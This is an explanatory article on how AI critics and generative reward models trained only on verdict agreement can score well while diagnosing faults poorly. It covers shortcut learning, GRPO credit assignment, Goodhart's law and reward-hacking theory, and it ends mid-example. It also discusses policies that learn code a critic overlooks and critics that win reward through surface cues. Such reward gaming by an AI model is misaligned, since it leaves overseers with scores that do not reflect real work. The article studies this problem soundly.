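# When AI Critics Are Rewarded for Agreeing with a Reference: Accurate Verdicts and Poor Diagnosis

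## What AI critics do and how they are scored against a reference

An AI critic is a model that assesses another model's output. It takes a task and an answer and produces a verdict and a critique. The verdict is its final decision, such as "incorrect", a score of 6 out of 10, or "A is better than B". The critique is the text that gives the critic's reasons. Critics today are mostly large language models, and they assess outputs ranging from a one-paragraph summary to the log of a coding agent that took hundreds of steps on a software project.

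Developers usually train and score critics by how well their output agrees with a reference, which may be a label, a score or a human-written critique. Often they compare only the verdict, so a critic can earn full marks even if it blames something harmless or names no fault. Most research directly on this problem dates from 2025 and 2026, though it draws on older work about code review, machine translation and, for its central concern, monetary policy.

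### What critics are for

The most straightforward use of AI critics is to advise people. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022, OpenAI) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. People who had the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, which attaches comments to quoted lines of a program. Paid reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience spent around fifty minutes on each example but caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

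A critique can also go to a model instead of a person. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic to give feedback to a second model, which then rewrites its code. A mistaken critique may well lead the second model to make the wrong changes.

Finally, critics supply reward in reinforcement learning, where a model under training (the policy) produces outputs, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the kind of output that scored higher. An ordinary program can often compute this number for arithmetic or code, but not for a message comforting a friend who has lost a job, so developers have a critic do it. A critic in this role is called a generative reward model. The word "generative" distinguishes it from older reward models, which output a number without reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*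 (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists role-play and social intelligence among the tasks that such models can judge and rule-based checkers cannot.

### One wrong program, three critiques

Suppose someone asks for a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and a model answers with this Python code:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        s = s + i
    return s
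```

The code has an off-by-one error. In Python, `range(1, n)` stops at n − 1, so the loop leaves out the last number, and `sum_to(4)` returns 6 where it should return 10. The repair is to write `range(1, n + 1)`. Three critics assess the code and return the following:

- "Incorrect. The loop ends at n − 1, so the total leaves out n."
- "Incorrect. The variable name s is too short and makes the function return the wrong total."
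- "Incorrect. The logic is flawed."

The reference is the label "incorrect", which came from a unit test, a small automatic check of what a program returns. All three critics' verdicts match this label, so each critic gets full marks.

Only the critique about the loop would help the programmer fix the code. A programmer who believed the complaint about the name would rename s, run the code and get 6 again. "The logic is flawed" is true, but the programmer already knew that from the failed test. The three critiques differ in diagnostic quality, which is how well a critique identifies, locates and explains the real faults without inventing others. The critique that blamed the variable name is an example of spurious correctness, in which a correct verdict comes with an unsound critique.

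Real critics can also reach the right verdict with a poor diagnosis. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a generative reward model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picked the better one, but its critique described both as factually correct. The human annotator objected that the losing answer contained historical errors.

Measuring diagnostic quality takes more work than checking a verdict. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it caught a specific bug the researchers already knew about, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. Some of these qualities conflict, since longer critiques caught more real bugs but also invented more. Raters agreed more when they had a description of the known bug. To get such descriptions,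 the team paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in working answers and describe them.

Saunders and colleagues trained models to decide whether an answer contains flaws, write a critique of it, judge whether a given critique is valid and helpful, and rewrite the answer using a critique. Treating these as separate tasks let the team compare how well a model detects bad answers with how well it explains what is wrong with them. They found no clear trend of this gap narrowing as models grew, and took this as a sign that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques.

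### Four kinds of reference

The simplest reference is a binary label. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a programming question with a candidate solution and has it write a critique that ends in True or False. The reward is 1 if that final judgment matches the label and 0 otherwise. In *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026), a critic reads the full record of a coding agent's attempt and predicts whether the result passes its unit tests. The reward is +1 if the prediction is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Both are verdict-only rewards, so the rest of the critique has no effect on the score.

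Even a binary label can be imprecise. Ruan and colleagues labelled a solution True if it passed more than 80% of its tests, because some tests ran so long that correct programs could time out. A program with an off-by-one error that causes failures only in rare cases could therefore be labelled True, and a critic that found the error and answered False would get no reward.

When the critic gives a graded score, the reference is also a number, such as a teacher's 4 out of 10. A natural choice is to lower the reward as the critic's score gets further from the reference. A critic that gives 5 then gets a higher reward than one that gives 9, and neither has to identify where the work lost marks.

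A pairwise preference consists of two answers and a label marking the better one. The critic earns a reward of 1 for picking that answer and 0 for picking the other. Random guessing would earn the reward half the time, so a critic can be rewarded despite bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute this problem to the small number of possible outcomes. By contrast, bad reasoning on a long math problem seldom produces the correct numerical answer.

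A human-written critique is the only one of these references that can be used to check the critic's reasons. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2022) collected such critiques from GitHub, where programmers comment on one another's changes, and trained a model, CodeReviewer, to write them. They kept only the earliest comment when a piece of code had several, so a model that made an equally good point from the next comment would not match the reference.

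### Scoring a critique by its words

Comparing two critiques requires a measure of similarity, whereas labels can simply be checked for a match. The traditional measure is lexical overlap, which counts shared words and word sequences. BLEU, from machine translation, calculates the share of the critic's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the critic's text is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, from research on summarisation, mostly measures the share of the reference's words or sequences that appear in the critic's text.

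A human reference for the program above might be "the loop stops one step too early". A critic that writes "the loop starts one step too early" is wrong, because the loop starts where it should. But six of its seven words match the reference, as do four of its six word pairs, two of its five triples and one of its four runs of four. Its BLEU is the fourth root of 6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4, or about 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ROUGE on single words is 6/7, or 0.86. Another critic that writes "n is missing from the sum" is right, but it shares only the word "the" with the reference. Its ROUGE is therefore 1/7, or 0.14, and its BLEU is zero because no word pairs match.

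Li and colleagues give a real example. A programmer lowered the priority of a log message so that users would no longer see it by default, and the human reviewer objected that users then couldn't tell how their server was configured. CodeReviewer generated much the same objection, which scored 7.97 out of 100. Codex, an OpenAI code model, generated an unrelated comment that this was a good example of how to use the docker, which scored 8.83.

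Researchers have also used these measures as training rewards, mainly for translation and summarisation. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that models trained this way produced non-fluent text that scored well.

### How a reward changes a critic

Ruan and colleagues and Hu and Chong both train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each input the critic writes several outputs, eight in both of these projects. Each output i receives a reward r_i, and the method turns it into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

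$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative one less so. A cap limits how much a single update can change the model, and a penalty limits how far the model drifts from a fixed earlier version.

Suppose six of eight critiques of the faulty program end in "incorrect" and two in "correct". With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the six each get an advantage of +0.58 and the two each get −1.73. Each critique's advantage applies to every word in it, so the sentence that blames the variable name gets the same advantage as the sentence that finds the fault in the loop. If all eight verdicts are right, every advantage is zero, and the critic learns nothing from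 this program, however poor its critiques were.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If only one of eight outputs reaches the right verdict, its advantage is 2.65, whether it found the fault or guessed.

### Why developers use agreement anyway

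Critics are scored on verdicts alone largely because reference verdicts take less work to collect than written critiques. Unit tests run unattended, while a careful human critique of one program can take most of an hour. Hu and Chong had a stronger model write out reasoning for 10,390 of their training records. The other 91.3% of the training data had test results but no written reasoning, and a verdict-only reward could use all of it. The comparison is also objective in that checking one label against another requires no second judge whose own mistakes would need checking.

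A critic's agreement with the reference is some evidence that its critique is sound, but disagreement is stronger evidence that the critique is flawed. Wang and colleagues found that when a generative reward model chose the wrong answer, its critique was almost always flawed too. Penalizing wrong verdicts therefore seldom penalizes a good diagnosis, but rewarding correct ones is less safe because a substantial share of the correct choices they examined also came with flawed critiques.

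Training on agreement has practical benefits too. Ruan and colleagues mainly wanted to improve models' coding rather than their critiques. When they turned 20% of a small model's coding exercises into critique exercises, its score on a standard coding benchmark rose to 59.0, which was 2.4 points above the same model trained on coding alone. Hu and Chong's critic went from 57% accuracy to 66% after studying the written reasoning, and to 78% after reinforcement learning. About 66% of the attempts in the test set had passed their unit tests, so a critic that always answered "passed" would have matched theirs before reinforcement learning. The final 78% is still real progress, since the critic now recognises 64% of failed attempts and the untrained model recognised almost none. Hu and Chong leave to future work whether its explanations are coherent and rest on evidence.

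The standard reason to worry about optimising a figure like that comes from central banking. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and the economist Charles Goodhart reviewed its troublesome results in a paper for a Sydney conference in July 1975, later reprinted as a book chapter (Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*). According to a bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, the paper contains the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Central banks had targeted certain measures of the money supply because they had tracked national income, but the relationship broke down once policy relied on it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, repeat the law's wording, that a pattern found in past data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist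 Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Developers want critics to diagnose soundly, and they use agreement with the reference as a proxy that they can compute and optimise. Among critics that haven't been trained to agree, those with more accurate verdicts may well be better at diagnosis. Training critics to agree can weaken this link for several reasons, some of which don't require the critic to deliberately game the measure.

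## Why agreement can rise while diagnosis gets worse

### Verdicts that are easy to guess

A critic that can only answer "correct" or "incorrect" can often be right without finding a fault. Suppose the faulty programs in a training set tend to be shorter than the working ones and have fewer comments. A critic can learn surface cues like these from the labels and rightly call many faulty programs "incorrect" without locating their faults.

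A small model shows what this does to the scores. Let d be the probability that the critic finds the real fault (or, for a working program, establishes that there is none). When it does, its verdict is right 95% of the time. When it doesn't, it goes by surface cues, which give the right verdict with probability c. Its accuracy is then

$$A = 0.95\,d + c\,(1-d)$$

With d = 0.3 and c = 70%, accuracy is 77.5%. Of those points, 28.5 come from diagnosis, so 37% of the correct verdicts depend on a diagnosis. If training raises c to 85% while d falls to 0.1, accuracy rises to 86%, but only 11% of the correct verdicts depend on a diagnosis. The critic now finds a third as many faults as before, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would release it as an improvement.

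The formula also shows why training might take that route. At the start, raising c by one point adds 0.7 points of accuracy, while raising d by one point adds only 0.25, because the cues would have produced the right verdict in most of those cases anyway. By the end, the gains are 0.9 and 0.1 points. The better the cues work, the less accuracy a critic gains from learning to diagnose, and it would gain none if the cues reached 95% accuracy.

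High accuracy requires sound reasoning when answers are hard to guess. Suppose a model solves math problems with numerical answers, and unsound reasoning lands on the right number 1% of the time. With d = 0.3, its accuracy is 29%, and sound reasoning accounts for 98% of its correct answers. Unless its guesses improve, it can reach 77.5% only by raising d to 0.81. Wang and colleagues point out that, for this reason, people who train models on mathematics already drop true/false and multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to fill in the answer. A comparison of two answers can't be rewritten this way because it has two possible outcomes by design.

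Correct answers can come from flawed reasoning in mathematics too. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge read solutions with correct final answers from three language models and found unreliable reasoning in 20–40% of them. When they trained one model on final answers alone, its accuracy rose but the share with unreliable reasoning stayed near 30%. A model can also reach a hard-to-guess number by recalling it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls jumps to a remembered answer without a valid derivation "Miracle Steps".

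These figures are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that the mismatch is extremely rare in mathematics. The two teams used different problems and different AI judges, and judges vary a lot in strictness. Ding and colleagues themselves found that several models treated an unsimplified fraction as an error. But even if the 30% figure is right, the flawed share stayed constant while accuracy rose, so sound solutions also became more common. A constant flawed share is a much milder problem than a fall in d.

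### Equal rewards for unequal reasons

A critic can use surface cues to score well without diagnosing. Whether it learns to do this depends on how training distributes reward among critiques. In the GRPO group of eight from the previous section, the six critiques with right verdicts each got an advantage of +0.58, and the two with wrong verdicts each got −1.73. If only two of the six argue soundly, all six still receive the same reinforcement.

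This is the credit assignment problem. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward does not show which reasoning step caused the success. Wang and colleagues split the probability of an output into the probability of the critique and the probability of the verdict given that critique, and they treat verdict-only training as supervising only the verdict part. The update also changes the critique part, but without any information about whether the critique is true. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above the starting model's, but "success" there means whatever earns the reward.

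Equal reinforcement doesn't cause a drift towards shortcuts on its own. If the six critiques with right verdicts all become more probable at the same rate, a third of them will still be sound. The drift may arise because shortcuts are easier to produce. A model that has seen thousands of code reviews can write "the logic is flawed" every time, but may trace a loop correctly in only one attempt out of five. The easy critique then appears in more samples and is reinforced more often. Length can add to the drift, because the version of GRPO that Wang and colleagues give averages each critique's contribution over its words. Each word of a 20-word guess therefore gets ten times the weight of a word in a 200-word analysis.

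A tie in the reward also lets small influences decide the outcome. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when several actions tie for the best value, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the optimal policy jump from one to another. Xu applies this to models rewarded only for the final answer, which may reach it by a shortcut and then make up a plausible justification. Developers often add small terms to rewards, for instance to discourage rambling. If two critiques get the same verdict reward and one is shorter, even a tiny penalty on length makes the shorter one optimal.

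Xu's theorem concerns the best possible policy, which a real training run may never reach, but with GRPO even a tiny penalty can do harm in practice. Suppose all eight verdicts are right, four critiques have 10 words and four have 100, and the penalty is 0.0001 per word. The rewards are 0.999 and 0.990. Their standard deviation is 0.0045, and dividing by it turns the small difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The critic would have learned nothing from this group without the penalty, because all eight rewards would have been equal. Now it is trained at full strength to write shorter critiques, whatever the longer ones found. Xu also proves that a bonus for varied output (entropy regularisation) removes the sudden jumps but makes the policy more random.

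### The case that agreement favours sound reasons

There is also a good argument that rewarding agreement favours sound critiques, even though no one reads them, and the group of eight illustrates it. Critiques with wrong verdicts are almost always flawed, so we can assume that both of the wrong ones here were unsound. The two sound critiques then have an average advantage of +0.58, while the six unsound ones average −0.19 because the two with wrong verdicts have large negative advantages.

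Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same probability for unsound reasoning, p the share of outputs with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, the expected advantages are

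$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Sound reasoning therefore does better on average than unsound reasoning whenever α is greater than β. In the critic model, p is d, α is 0.95 and β is c. With d = 0.3 and c = 70%, sound critiques get +0.42 on average and unsound ones get −0.18. With d = 0.1 and c = 85%, the averages are +0.26 and −0.03. For the math problems, with a 1% guess rate and d = 0.3, they are +1.45 and −0.62. The theorem thus supports the intuition that hard-to-guess answers push a model towards real reasoning, and it predicts a weaker push in the same direction when guessing is easy.

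If that were a complete account, d could never fall from 0.3 to 0.1 while c stayed below 95%. Wen and colleagues do conclude that the share of sound reasoning rises steadily, but that conclusion requires more than a positive average, because a critic's attempts at a sound critique sometimes fail.

Suppose the critic traces the code 60% of the time and uses a shortcut the other 40%. Half of the traces find the fault, and their verdicts are right 95% of the time. The rest end in a guess that is right half the time. The shortcut's verdicts are right 85% of the time. This is the same critic as before: d is 0.3, the unsound critiques are right 70% of the time, and overall accuracy is 77.5%. The sound critiques still have a positive average advantage. But tracing is right only 72.5% of the time when failed traces are included, so its average advantage is −0.12, while the shortcut's is +0.18. If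 training mainly changes how often the critic starts to trace, the critic will trace less. At 20% tracing, d is 0.1 and accuracy is 82.5%. If the shortcut also improves to a little over 89%, accuracy reaches 86%, and the critic is in the worse state from the opening example.

The result therefore depends on whether attempting a diagnosis, counting failed attempts, beats the best available shortcut. Training could also make tracing more successful, which would shift the balance back toward diagnosis. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not hold, because biases from a model's earlier training can happen to produce right answers, and the reward will then reinforce those biases.

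Their experiments give the optimistic view some support. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training on final answers, and counted a solution only if its answer was correct and an AI verifier accepted its reasoning. On two recent sets of competition problems, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. In their own training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the earliest steps, but slowly. On the easier training questions, a substantial fraction of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps, when nearly all the final answers were right. Binary verdicts resemble these easier questions, because a model that samples a few verdicts will usually hit the right one.

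Other researchers doubt that outcome rewards create new reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that, given hundreds of attempts, an untrained model can solve nearly all the problems its trained version solves. On this view, training mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's successes were lucky answers with bad reasoning. Both sides could be partly right. In either case, the worry is that if an AI critic starts out guessing verdicts well but rarely diagnosing problems correctly, training will mostly reinforce the guessing.

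### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Shortcuts are one way a proxy can diverge from its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four such ways, only some of which can make diagnosis worse.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. A developer who tests twenty critics and keeps the one with the most accurate verdicts will probably find its diagnoses less impressive than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. But in their simple model the selected critic still tends to diagnose better than the average one, so this variant cannot explain why diagnosis gets worse as agreement rises.

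In extremal Goodhart, selecting on a proxy leads to cases unlike those in which anyone checked that the proxy tracks the goal. Suppose a developer grades fifty untrained critics with accuracies between 55% and 75% and finds that the more accurate ones also locate more faults. This is weak evidence about a critic with 92% accuracy, which may have reached that score by learning which working programs the unit tests wrongly fail. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such situations to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the behaviour changes sharply.

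Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with a goal but does not cause it, so optimising the measure may not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers are often long, so a reward model may learn to score length, and optimising that score yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a careful reviewer reaches the verdict "incorrect" by finding the fault, but verdict-only training rewards a correct verdict however the critic reaches it. Accuracy can therefore rise without better diagnosis, even though the two are correlated among untrained critics.

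The adversarial variant requires an agent with goals of its own. The clearest case is a policy that learns to write code whose faults the critic overlooks. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "cobra effects", named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people started to breed them. Like the breeders, a critic that discovers surface cues raises the measure in a way its developers hadn't considered, but it doesn't need to plan or intend this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of 2022 too weak for deliberate strategies and warned that its results might not carry over to models capable of them.

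The causal variant fits the fall in d best, and the extremal variant explains why reassuring results from checks on ordinary critics may not hold after training. Adversarial effects are mainly a concern once a policy trains against the critic.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A developer can't use any of these categories to tell in advance whether a given proxy is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for a guarantee in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If diagnosis is the true goal, the two critics from the opening example are such a pair.

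Their main theorem applies when the policies under consideration include every policy that chooses among actions at random, with any probabilities. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, and its expected reward is a linear function of that point. Unless one of the two reward functions is constant or both increase in the same direction, some small step from any interior point will raise one and lower the other. The theorem also covers the set of all policies within some fixed margin of the best proxy score, so a developer can't avoid this result by considering only critics with high accuracy.

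For a finite list of policies, by contrast, useful unhackable proxies always exist. The paper's example is a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth one point. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no plan that scores higher on those two is worse overall. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. If a right verdict, the location of the fault and its explanation are each worth one point, a verdict-only reward resembles the attic-only one. A critique that locates and explains the fault but reaches the wrong verdict is worth two points and gets zero.

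Such critiques are rare, but the definition is so strict that one pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either of them. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, which text of limited length satisfies. It shows that agreement can't be a safe proxy for critics in general, but not how often it goes wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers face. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy, and that policy is also the baseline for judging what counts as hacking. For a critic, the natural baseline is its own diagnoses before training.

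*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why performance often improves before it declines. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and true rewards point in different directions. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving a policy through the interior in the direction of the proxy reward also increases the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction and has to move along the face, which may reduce the true reward.

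In a simplified example, a critic puts effort x into tracing and effort y into surface cues, with a total of at most 1. Agreement is x + 2y, and diagnosis is x. If x and y both start at 0.1, the steepest path for increasing agreement raises both until total effort reaches 1, at about x = 0.37 and y = 0.63. After that, agreement can grow only if cues replace tracing, so x falls until it reaches 0. Diagnosis therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.37 and then falls to 0, while agreement rises throughout.

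The team measured how often such declines occur in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random decision problems. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases across 30,400 data points. That rate depends on how the team generated the worlds and rewards, so it can't be used to predict how often critics will show the same decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found similar curves in language models.

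Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training in time. It requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training ends when the proxy gain per unit of distance moved drops below the length of the proxy's reward vector times sin θ. In the example above, setting θ to the true angle of 63 degrees gives a threshold of 2.0. Agreement grows by 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, so the rule stops the critic at the corner.

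The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world, because it has to allow for every true reward within the angle, including ones that would have kept rising. If the bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule is also hard to apply to a language model, because the distances involve the probabilities of an enormous number of texts and estimating θ would require graded critiques, which developers use agreement to avoid collecting. As a rough guide, small gains in agreement are suspect when they come with large changes in the critic's output.

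A third line of theory concerns what a very high proxy score implies, leaving aside the training process. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, and finds only a weak effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, the relationship between M and G can reverse among the top scores. That analysis assumes the goal and the discrepancy are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). They call Goodhart's law benign if the measure stops being informative at high scores but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below some ceiling, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum.

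When G and ξ are jointly normal and G varies more than ξ, they prove that the effect is benign. The expected goal among cases with M above a high threshold m is approximately

$$E[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\; m$$

Without the condition on the variances, higher scores can go with worse diagnosis. Let G be diagnosis and ξ the contribution of surface cues, and suppose that cues vary more between critics than diagnosis does and tend to displace it. If G has variance 1, ξ has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the factor in front of m is −0.25, so the highest-scoring critics are the worst at diagnosis, even without extreme outliers.

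Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which the discrepancy is prone to extreme values and tends to be large where the goal is small. The expected goal then falls to zero as the measure rises, and surprisingly, it falls faster when extreme discrepancies are less common. These results describe limits as M grows without bound, so they don't transfer directly to a critic's accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. But they suggest that the relation between cues and diagnosis matters at least as much as how noisy the measure is.

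### Observations that would tell the two cases apart

Both outcomes are possible in theory, and a critic's accuracy alone can't show which one has occurred. The simplest way to find out is to have people grade its critiques at several points in training. If agreement requires real diagnosis, d should rise with accuracy, and a growing share of the correct verdicts should have sound critiques. If the critic is relying on shortcuts, accuracy should rise while d stays flat or falls.

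Matched pairs of programs are an easier test to run. Each pair has a faulty program and a repaired copy that differs only in the fault, such as `range(1, n)` and `range(1, n + 1)`. Length, style and comments no longer help the critic tell which program is faulty, so c drops to 50%. The critic with d = 0.3 would score 63.5% on such pairs and the one with d = 0.1 would score 54.5%, the reverse of their order on the ordinary test. This assumes that the critics find faults as well in the new programs as in the old ones. Another test is to rename variables or delete comments while leaving the fault in place. A critic that relies on diagnosis should keep its verdict after these edits.

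A developer can also estimate how much agreement cues alone can produce by training a simple classifier on features like length and formatting. If the critic's gains are mostly on programs the classifier gets right, cues are the likelier explanation. Gains on programs the classifier gets wrong suggest diagnosis, though the critic may have found subtler cues than the classifier uses.

The most direct experiment would be to train two copies of a critic with the same verdict-only reward, one on ordinary programs and one on matched pairs. If easy guessing is the cause, the copy trained on matched pairs should become better at finding faults, even if its verdicts are less accurate. If both copies improve equally at diagnosis, the small number of possible verdicts matters less than the guessing argument implies.

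## Audits of existing judges: right verdicts, wrong reasons

Several research teams have graded finished models on their critiques as well as their verdicts. These audits measure how often a right verdict comes with a poor diagnosis. They can't show whether verdict-only rewards caused the problem, because they test each model only once. Most compare the critique with a reference set of reasons, so the results depend on who wrote those reasons and how strictly the auditors matched critiques to them.

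### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

To compare detecting flaws with explaining them, Saunders and colleagues trained one model on both tasks, so that it could use the same knowledge for each. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the team compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the team kept the answer that the model rated less likely to contain flaws. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the team kept the answer with the milder critique. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting flaws that it doesn't explain. The team also measured the quality of answers chosen at random, and called the differences between the three results generator-discriminator-critique gaps.

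Detection did better than explanation on summaries. The team also used artificial tasks in which a program could check both the answers and the critiques. Detection did better on a logic puzzle that asks for true or false values satisfying a list of conditions, while explanation did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. One possible reason is that the explanation method includes an outside check, so a model can propose a flaw it is unsure about and the checker will discard it if it is wrong.

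Saunders and colleagues point out that the gap on summaries may have arisen because the model recognised a particular contractor's writing style and learned that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. A model that relied on this cue would have no specific flaw to explain, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the model detected specific flaws and left them out.

The human judgments were also unreliable. People working alone found a flaw in 54% of the model's summaries, and people who saw model critiques found one in 78%. When contractors deliberately hid a flaw in a summary, other contractors found it 27% of the time without help and 45% with help. So some of the summaries that people judged flawless probably had flaws.

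### Splitting a critique into claims

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, automated the grading with a method called MetaCritique. GPT-4 writes its own answer and critique as references, and splits each critique into the smallest claims that make sense alone. Precision P is the share of the critic's claims that are true. Recall R is the share of the reference's claims that the critic states or implies. The overall score combines them:

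$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The earlier critique that blamed a program's wrong total on the short variable name s contains two claims. The first is that the name is too short, which is arguably true, and the second is that this causes the wrong total, which is false, so the critique's precision is 50%. If the reference's only claim is that the loop leaves out n, the critique's recall is zero, and so is its F1.

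The team tested the method on 100 questions with flawed answers, drawn from 16 public datasets. Two postgraduate students labelled the claims and a third reviewed their work. GPT-4 agreed with the resulting labels on 85–89% of claims, about as often as another student did. GPT-4's F1 scores correlated with those from the human labels at 0.84 for human-written critiques and 0.89 for model-written ones. When GPT-4 instead gave each critique a mark from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39.

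These correlations provide little evidence about the quality of the references, because the students worked from GPT-4's reference critiques and lists of claims. In a separate check, though, annotators rated the reference critiques 6.6 out of 7 on average.

The four critic models on the team's leaderboard had false claim rates between 19% and 30%, compared with 17% for human-written critiques. However, the human critiques had an F1 score of 64, behind GPT-3.5 at 69 and the 13-billion-parameter AUTO-J at 71. In the test set, human critiques contained 3.3 claims on average and GPT-4's references contained 7.0, so a person who named only the decisive fault would have had low recall. Sun and colleagues also consider recall unsuitable for creative tasks, where good critiques can differ widely.

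MetaCritique grades critiques without regard to a verdict, so it can't measure spurious correctness. Three papers from early 2026 examined both.

### How many human reasons a judge recovers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, took their reference reasons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators compared two answers to a request and explained their preference. The team sampled 1,000 comparisons, split equally between code, science and technical subjects, multilingual requests and general conversation. GPT-5 turned the annotators' comments on each comparison into a checklist of three to seven specific points, dropping vague remarks. The judge under test had to list a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and then give its verdict. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, scored from 0 to 1 how well each reason matched each point on the checklist.

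The resulting measure is called rationale consistency:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_k|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Here N is the number of comparisons, H_k is the human checklist for comparison k, and s_ij is the match between human point i and the judge's reason j. The pairing π can use each point and each reason only once, and the formula takes the pairing with the highest total. This stops a judge from earning credit several times for one broad remark. Suppose the human points are "the loop leaves out n" and "negative inputs go unhandled", and the judge's only relevant reason is "the loop and the edge cases are wrong", which scores 0.5 against both. That reason counts only once, so consistency is 25% instead of 50%.

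In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for advertising slogans for a product called Tips. The slogans were supposed to convey the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred answer B to answer A. Their checklist had four points: A never names the product, A uses hashtags, A's slogans exceed 100 characters, and B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

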